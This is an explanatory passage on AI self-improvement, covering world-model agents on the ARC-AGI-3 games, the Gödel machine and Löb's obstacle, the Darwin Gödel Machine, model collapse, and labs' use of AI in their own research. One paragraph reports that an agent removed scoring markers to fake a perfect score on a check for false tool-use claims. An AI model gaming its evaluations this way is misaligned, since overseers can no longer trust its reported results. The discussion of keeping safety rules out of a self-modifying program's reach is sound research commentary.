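A system can avoid the difficulties with weights by freezing them and revising an external memory. The best recent tests of this use ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click a square. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Later levels combine and extend the rules of earlier ones, so a player often has to revise a rule that worked before.

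A system's score on a level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 1, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the system takes. A system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the system doesn't finish scores zero. Thinking and running code don't count as actions.

Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest by design. The foundation does not accept scores on them as evidence of general progress, because developers can study the games while building their systems. It keeps the other 110 private and uses half of them to test commercial models.

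When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on these private games. But scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each image to the model and controls how much of its past the model can see. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Such deletion can make it hard for a model to revise a theory about a game, because it has to work out a new one on every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

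The effect is just as large on private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score in September was 62.7% with a standard harness, which gives a model only the notes it has chosen to keep. With a harness that also preserves its reasoning, its best score was 99.9%. Astra was not given the rules for each game's objects and controls, but its notes included compact versions of them. So a strong model can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games without much help from specially designed software, if it can remember what it has worked out.

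### Memento 3's rulebook

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, describe a system that keeps its knowledge of a game where people can read it. A frozen language model writes a rulebook in plain language, covering what the objects are, what each action does and what seems to complete a level. It then translates the rulebook into a Python program that predicts the next image. The rulebook and program together form the system's world model. The system works as follows:

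1. It takes an action and adds the resulting image to a complete record of the game.
2. The language model compares the image with the program's prediction. If they differ, it decides whether the rule is wrong or the program fails to carry out a correct rule.
3. If the rule is wrong, the model rewrites that part of the rulebook.
4. The model then updates the program to match.
5. A verifier replays the recorded actions through the new program. The system accepts the update only if the program reproduces every recorded image exactly, in all 4,096 squares, and the language model judges that the program still matches the rulebook. If either test fails, the model has to try again.

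For instance, the system may have a rule that a certain square turns a badge into its mirror image. If the badge rotates clockwise instead, the model replaces the rule with one that must account for every badge change so far, including the latest. An ordinary search program then looks for a sequence of actions that the Python program predicts will complete the level. The system carries out this plan one action at a time and stops as soon as an image differs from the prediction.

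The replay test does part of what a truth maintenance system does. It doesn't record which observation supports which rule, but it catches revisions that break earlier successes. It also helps prevent forgetting, much as mixing old examples into new training does. Both uses are practical here because a game produces hundreds of observations rather than trillions.

The system stores every version of the rulebook and program, so the model can look up a discarded rule or restore a program that a later change broke. In one game it went through 11 versions. Before its first action, it wrote down two competing ideas about how the orientation of some symbols mattered. Its observations settled that question, and evidence from later levels led it to reverse a rule about the cursor that it had been relying on.

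### Several rules for the same evidence

Passing the replay test doesn't make a rule true. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a game in which the player pushes boxes and every wall so far has stood in column 7. The record fits two rules equally well:

- A box stops when it reaches a wall.
- A box stops when it reaches column 7.

Suppose the next level has a wall in column 4. Using the first rule, the program predicts that the box will stop there, but using the second, it predicts that the box will slide through the wall and stop at column 7. Replaying the old record can't show which rule is right, because the two differ only about something the program hasn't seen.

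The language model favors shorter rulebooks and programs because simpler explanations usually carry over better to new cases. This may not help here, since the two rules are about equally simple. Knowledge from the model's training is probably more useful, because text about walls makes the first rule far more plausible. That is an advantage of having a general-purpose model propose the rules, but the same knowledge could mislead the system in a game whose objects behave unlike the things they resemble.

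A wrong rule can also keep the system from finding evidence against it. If the system has a rule that a door is permanently locked, its plans will avoid the door and it will never observe the door opening. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by keeping more than one world model at a time, much as de Kleer's system kept several sets of assumptions. All the models have to fit the same record, but the system picks one at random to make each plan, so it sometimes tests ideas that a single model would have ruled out. With two models on one long game, the number of actions fell from 899 to 597, though some of that difference could be luck because each version was run only once.

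### How much the rulebook contributes

Memento 3 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total, and got the maximum score on every game. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the same games, Opus 5 scored about 41 out of 100 with ARC Prize's standard harness, though at a slightly lower reasoning effort setting. Its verified score on the private games was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

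Memento 3 also gave the model a programming environment, a permanent record and a planner, so the gap between 41 and 100 can't be credited to the rulebook alone. Other systems with these advantages have completed the public games too. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the model that plays the game decide when to have a simulator built and when to ignore it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares agents that had to maintain different kinds of world model.

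| System | Language model | World model | Actions for all 183 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | | | 17,135 |
| Rodionov, text version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Written description | 10,111 |
| Tycho | GPT-5.6 Sol | Program, when the model asks for one | 7,766 |
| Rodionov, verified version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Description and program, tested by replay | 7,758 |
| Memento 3 | Claude Opus 5 | Rulebook and program, tested by replay | 7,518 |
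| Tycho | Claude Opus 5 | Program, when the model asks for one | 6,641 |

Tycho, which had no compulsory rulebook, needed fewer actions than Memento 3 with the same language model. Zhao and colleagues' own test suggests that the rulebook helps modestly. When they removed it on three games and changed nothing else, the system still got full marks on all three, but it took 677 actions instead of 617 and 830 language model turns instead of 678. The rulebook version did better on each game, though single runs can vary a great deal. One of Rodionov's agents scored under 5 on a game where the same design scored between 48 and 100 in three other settings.

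Rodionov's study has better evidence about replay testing. In the main part of the study, he tested four designs with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The design with replay testing, which also supplied ready-made program templates, had the highest average score in all four settings. It beat the next best design by 0.6 to 6.8 points and used roughly two to three times as much computing as the text-only design. Moving from the weaker model at lower effort to the stronger model at higher effort made a much bigger difference, raising the average across the four designs from 34 to 73. Requiring a program without the replay test sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from playing.

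A more accurate simulator doesn't always lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues tried a version of Tycho that repaired its simulator automatically after every failed prediction. The simulator reproduced the games much more accurately, but the system scored 83.1, compared with 88.5 when the model controlled the timing of repairs. Both versions ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, once per game. A simulator may predict every movement on the screen and still be wrong about the goal. Correcting every error may also divert effort from the few that affect the system's next decision.

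### Public games, exact worlds and Pong

Memento 3's results come from its makers, who tested it only on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They built its harness from the code of an earlier system, which Rodionov (2026) had also tested on those games in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. Anthropic released Opus 5 four months after the games became public, so the model's training data may include descriptions of them. Rodionov raises the same concern about his own results with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's scores for Astra are better evidence that such learning extends to unseen games, but they don't show that Memento 3's rulebook would help with those games.

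The replay test also relies on the games being deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If one recorded image in 100 contained a random error, a correct program would pass a replay of 300 images only about 5% of the time. The system would keep rejecting good rules or add special cases to explain the noise. Hospital records are much noisier. A system that learned from them would need to estimate how probable the observations are under each rule, and it could no longer discard a rule because of a single mismatch.

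Zhao and colleagues took a step in this direction with the video game Pong. The program never reproduced every image exactly, so they relaxed the test and judged it partly by how well it played. In the first version of the rulebook, the ball always left the paddle at an angle. A ball that hit the centre of the paddle and came back horizontally refuted this, and the language model, Opus 5, revised the rule twice. The final program won all three test games 21–0 without further help from the language model. It had learned from 9,504 frames of play, while two well-known neural world-model systems had used 400,000. But Opus 5 had almost certainly read about Pong, whereas those systems started with no knowledge of the game.

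### Memento 3 and the five premises

Memento 3 meets the first premise by combining a generalist with a specialist simulator, though unusually, the generalist writes the simulator during the game. It also meets the second premise within a game, because the rules it learned on early levels helped it with later ones. It is still unclear whether the same method would produce a sound model of a hospital or a factory.

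Memento 3 does not substantially meet the third premise, because its rulebook describes the game and not the system playing it. It does have some information about itself, since it can consult its earlier rulebooks and has to determine whether a failed prediction came from a bad rule or a bad program. But it keeps no record of which kinds of rule it tends to get wrong or how often it misjudges its own programs.

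This limits how far it supports the fourth premise. In these games, it turned failed predictions into working rules with little help from people, and did so more reliably than any of the early programs. But it used only a world model, while the premise is about a system that also uses a self-model.

Zhao and colleagues describe the process as recursive self-improvement, since each revised world model guides the exploration that leads to the next revision. The process improves the system's knowledge of one game but leaves the language model and the procedure for revising rules unchanged, whereas Eurisko could change the heuristics it learned with. Zhao and colleagues also did not test the fifth premise's requirement that completing one game make the next one easier. A system with a better self-model might find that it often mistakes an object's position for the cause of an event, as in the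 example of the wall in column 7, and check for that mistake early in the next game.

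## Whether a system's improvements to itself can build on one another

The conjecture's fifth premise requires that a system's earlier improvements make later ones larger, faster or easier to find. Learning one game well, as Memento 3 did, is not enough to satisfy it.

### One improvement, many improvements and a better improver

Suppose that MYCIN, joined to a language model, writes its missing rule about pregnancy. It might then fill other gaps by the same method, or it might also improve the method and find gaps it would previously have missed. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls progress by a fixed method "weak" recursive self-improvement, and improvement of the method itself "strong". Zhang and colleagues use this distinction in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that no system in use has convincingly achieved the strong form.

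Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose the first round of changes gains 10 points on an open-ended scale, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 10n if r is 1.

| Ratio r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 100 |
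| 1 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 572.7 | none |

The totals differ enormously in the long run but only slightly at first. After two rounds, a system with a ratio of 0.9 has gained 19 points and one with a ratio of 1.1 has gained 21, so a short experiment may not distinguish them.

Real gains need not follow a constant ratio. If each round's gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains keep shrinking, but their total eventually passes any limit. Growing gains don't prove that the improver has got better, since researchers may have given it more computing power. A better test is to give the original and improved systems the same new thing to improve, with the same resources, and compare the results.

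### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for strong self-improvement, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile:

1. Its designers give it a starting program, a measure of success, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what they know of its surroundings.
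2. While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches through possible proofs from these axioms.
3. The search looks for a proof that a particular rewrite, made now, would lead to more expected success than keeping the present code and searching further.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from accepting a small improvement if its axioms imply that waiting for a larger one would be better. Schmidhuber could therefore show that every rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms and the measure of success.

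This guarantee fails if an axiom about the machine's surroundings is false, because a valid proof can then recommend a harmful change, and nobody can write reliable axioms for a hospital. Some good changes have no proof, because any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, as Gödel showed. Others may have proofs too long to find. Zhang and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible rewrite, whether the rewrite is an improvement. They avoid this problem by judging only what a program does within a limited number of steps. The Gödel machine could improve its own ability to improve, but it might also search forever without changing anything.

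### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher raises a further problem, because the machine will act on proofs that the old searcher hasn't found. Ideally, the old system would approve the change only after proving that whatever its successor proves is true. But if the successor reasons by the same rules, and those rules are consistent, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the old system can't prove this.

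Let T be a formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true"), then T proves P. The proof uses the kind of self-reference that lets a program print its own text. Assume T proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P", or □S → P.
2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves □S → P. It can also check its own proof of S, so it proves □S, and therefore P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □S → □P.
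3. Together with the assumption □P → P, this means that T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S, and can therefore prove □S.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

A medical system can prove "if my successor proves that this dose of a drug is safe, then the dose is safe" only if it can already prove that the dose is safe. It therefore can't give general approval to proofs it hasn't found, even though finding such proofs is the main reason for wanting a successor that searches better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

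One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms. A system with an extra axiom stating that T is sound can trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can only trust a system weaker than itself, so the axioms weaken with each generation. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a system assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Its beliefs about those probabilities can then be accurate to within any margin, however small, but not exact. Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

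The obstacle also doesn't block every kind of self-improvement. A system could still prove that a faster sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one, because that proof doesn't require trusting the successor's reasoning in general. A long series of such changes could add up to a large improvement.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites its own code and checks the changes with tests instead of proofs. It is a coding agent that modifies the Python software that gives its language model tools and instructions, but leaves the model itself unchanged.

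1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the agent has attempted and suggests a change.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

In 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

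The agents improve themselves by editing code, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at making the next improvement. The researchers tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the edits. The agents in that version also improved, but their progress levelled off sooner. This is some of the most direct evidence for the fifth premise, because the two versions differed in whether the agent making the edits improved. However, the evidence comes from only a few runs, each of which took about two weeks.

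The archive also mattered, since a version that always built on the latest agent did much worse, partly because some of the best agents had ancestors with poor scores. An agent's score is therefore a poor measure of its ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues describe a later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, that instead estimates the long-term prospects of an agent's whole line of descendants.

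Unlike a proof, a test can be passed by manipulating how it is scored. In one experiment, researchers scored agents on how rarely they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. A heuristic in Eurisko had earned its high score in much the same way about forty years earlier.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system also from 2025, applies a similar method to programs other than itself. People supply a starting program and code that scores it. Gemini models generate edits, the scoring code runs each new version, and a database keeps a varied set of good versions for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also wrote a rule for assigning work to Google's computers that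 recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, this means Gemini helped to speed up the development of Gemini models. But a 1% saving would hardly bring forward the next model's release, and finding it didn't obviously make further savings easier to find.

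The language model's ability affects whether this kind of loop works. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite a short program for improving other programs. The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

### Learning from one's own output

These systems do not change the language model's weights. A model can also train on its own answers, keeping those it rates as correct. This works only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

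Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. When it checks its work, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the answers it keeps are right. If training makes all its answers as accurate as the ones it kept, its accuracy rises by 24 points.

If the check always misses the same kinds of error, the gain falls from 24 points to zero in the second round, because the check accepts all the remaining wrong answers. In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in several families of language models and found that repeated rounds stopped helping after two or three. The gap was wider in models trained with more computing power, so better models may gain more from each round, but the study didn't show that the gains could continue indefinitely. A verifier that doesn't share the model's errors, such as a proof checker,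 avoids this particular limit.

Training a model on unfiltered output from earlier models can make it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval buildings produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a fact appears in 1% of texts, a sample of 100 texts will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can models trained on its output.

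Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on throwing the original data away. They analysed a simple case in which each model fits a line to data and then generates noisy data for the next one. If every generation replaces the old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times what it was after the first. If the new data joins the old, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total and contributes 1/i² as much error:

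1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its value after the first round. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. But Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding by Elvis Dohmatob's group that even a tiny share of machine-made data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model. The two findings are compatible, because error can stay within a limit without shrinking. Keeping the original data protects what a model has already learned, but to learn more, the model needs information from somewhere else, such as a test or an experiment.

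### Practice in games

A game can supply new information at every step. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used this to train an agent that plays three-dimensional games with a keyboard and mouse. After learning from people's play in other games, the agent practised in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that the team had kept out of its earlier training. One Gemini model set tasks that looked achievable, such as gathering berries. Another watched a video of each of the agent's attempts and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trained the agent on the scored attempts and repeated the cycle.

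The agent's first version succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and later versions succeeded at all of them. Their average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini grader scored both the practice and the final results, so the agent may partly have learned to do what the grader scores highly. More convincing evidence comes from a separate trial in which a person gave the agent instructions. An agent that had practised got much further through the game's sequence of technologies than one that had not, and built a shelter within an hour.

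After SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by the world model Genie 3, its scores rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. Practice in one setting can therefore make an agent more capable in another, but this result doesn't show that the agent became a faster learner. The models that set and graded the tasks did not improve along with it.

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, compared several methods using a grader that the agent couldn't influence. They wrote 500 short tasks for ten Game Boy games from five series. An agent could practise only in the first game of each series, without demonstrations or game-specific rewards, and ordinary software judged the tests by comparing images of the screen. An agent based on the language model Gemma-4-31B completed 40.7% of the tasks without any practice. The researchers then tried three ways of improving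 it:

- They trained a world model for each game, which the agent used to predict the result of each button press. The share of tasks completed fell by 3.4% in relative terms, apparently because the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful.
- They had the agent invent tasks, judge its own attempts and train on the ones it considered successful. Completion fell to 22.6%, and in Pokémon Red it fell from 38.8% to 8.2%.
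- They trained small exploring programs to seek out unfamiliar screens, and had the language model write a guide based on what these programs found. Completion rose to 41.5%. It went from 72% to 88% in one Bomberman game but fell by a quarter or more, in relative terms, in both Deja Vu games.

The task-inventing method closely resembles the way SIMA 2 practiced but had the opposite result. Ashok and colleagues suspect that their agent often misjudged whether it had succeeded and so trained on failures. SIMA 2's team had adjusted the instructions for its grader to match people's preferences, and SIMA 2 started with much more training in games. The studies also measured success differently, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the opposite results.

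According to *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of models that agents can learn from, bad feedback does more harm when it changes an agent's weights than when it only informs the next decision. This could explain why some errors did more harm than others. In *GameBoyWorlds*, the inaccurate world models affected single moves and did little damage, whereas training on misjudged attempts affected everything the agent did afterwards.

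### The introspection threshold

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues explain differently why self-improvement stalls. They propose an introspection threshold, a level of self-knowledge that a system must reach to keep improving without help. Below it, errors accumulate and progress levels off or reverses.

The idea that a system's improvements to itself can build on one another comes from John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. He proposed a machine with three working parts and a description of the whole machine. A constructor builds whatever the description specifies, a copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in turn. The result is a second machine with its own copy of the description. A change to the description can produce a more capable machine, which passes the change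 on. Von Neumann thought that machines below some critical size could make only things simpler than themselves.

Zhang and colleagues use simulation instead of building. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, score the result, and write a modified version of itself, which can then do the same. They prove that a series of such changes can lead from this program to any other program. They also prove that, within their formal model, a self-contained program can deliberately change every part of itself only if it contains a complete description of itself.

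The proofs concern which programs a system can reach and don't show that those programs are better. One step relies on a procedure that tries every possible string of symbols in order of length, so it would eventually write an excellent addition to the program, but only after an enormous number of useless ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that improvement depends on how the system scores its changes, and that nobody has a measure of complexity that would locate the threshold.

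Improvement can also happen without much self-knowledge. Biological evolution produced brains although no organism had inspected its own genes. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training without a model of how Gemini thinks. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself although it can read only its own software, not the weights of the language model inside it. A system needs access to whatever it changes, but it doesn't necessarily need to understand it if a test can reject the bad changes.

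Zhang and colleagues can fairly reply that people designed the tests in the artificial cases, and that their conjecture is about systems that improve without such help. But this leaves open whether these systems stall because they lack a self-model or because they lack a good verifier. Zhang and colleagues also grant that model collapse would affect a system with a perfect self-model.

Self-knowledge could still make improvement much faster. Suppose each proposed change takes an hour to test. If one change in 100 helps, the system needs about 100 hours to find an improvement. If a record of its own errors helps it propose better changes, raising that rate to one in ten, it needs about ten hours. This guidance might also keep gains from shrinking so quickly as the easy improvements run out. Researchers could test this by running the Darwin Gödel Machine twice with the same budget, once with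 the records of its failures and once with only its scores.

The first of the two proofs has a practical consequence that doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that can rewrite all its own code can also rewrite any safety rule stored there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people should keep such rules, and the means of enforcing them, where the program can't change them. The same precaution would have protected the scores in Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

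### AI systems in AI research

AI companies are now making the largest attempt at self-improvement by using their models to help build the next ones. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development on its models. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. According to Anthropic's own post, the share was under 1% in February, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

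OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

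These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the time needed to develop a model and now took none, development would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any help from AI in improving a model, while others reserve the term for a process without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that the weaker kind has gone on for years. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks the fully autonomous kind is getting close and calls pursuing it probably the worst idea in human history.

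Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Greater efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. It may directly make further discoveries easier or harder, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

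a + bc > 1,

where a is the direct effect on discovery of a 1% rise in efficiency, c is its effect on AI capability, and b is the effect on discovery of a 1% rise in capability, all as percentages. If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and c is 2, for example, the sum is 0.7. Efficiency then keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. Unlike the ratio in the earlier table, a value below 1 here implies slowing growth and not a ceiling.

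Cunningham and colleagues applied this to real systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation rough and say the figure seems to be rising, so the result doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

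A loop with 9/15, or 60%, of the necessary strength would still have a large effect. If the relationships in the model stayed constant, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop, given the same growth in staff and computing power. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

The inputs to the estimate are weak. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer adds per day, but more code need not mean more discoveries. A better estimate would also require data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

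The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. As AI speeds up some parts of the work, the parts it can't speed up take up more of the remaining time, as human approval does in Gwern's argument about tools and agents. Some processes also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, as might be true of the kind of operation that AlphaEvolve improved, no change can more than double its speed. Experiments may be a bottleneck too. They used an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a cleverer system may still have to wait for the results.

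In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which he thought would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because discoveries may get harder more quickly than the automated researchers improve. Acceleration could also remain limited to some tasks. AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising code, which they can test in minutes, but slowly at giving medical advice, which takes patients and years to test.
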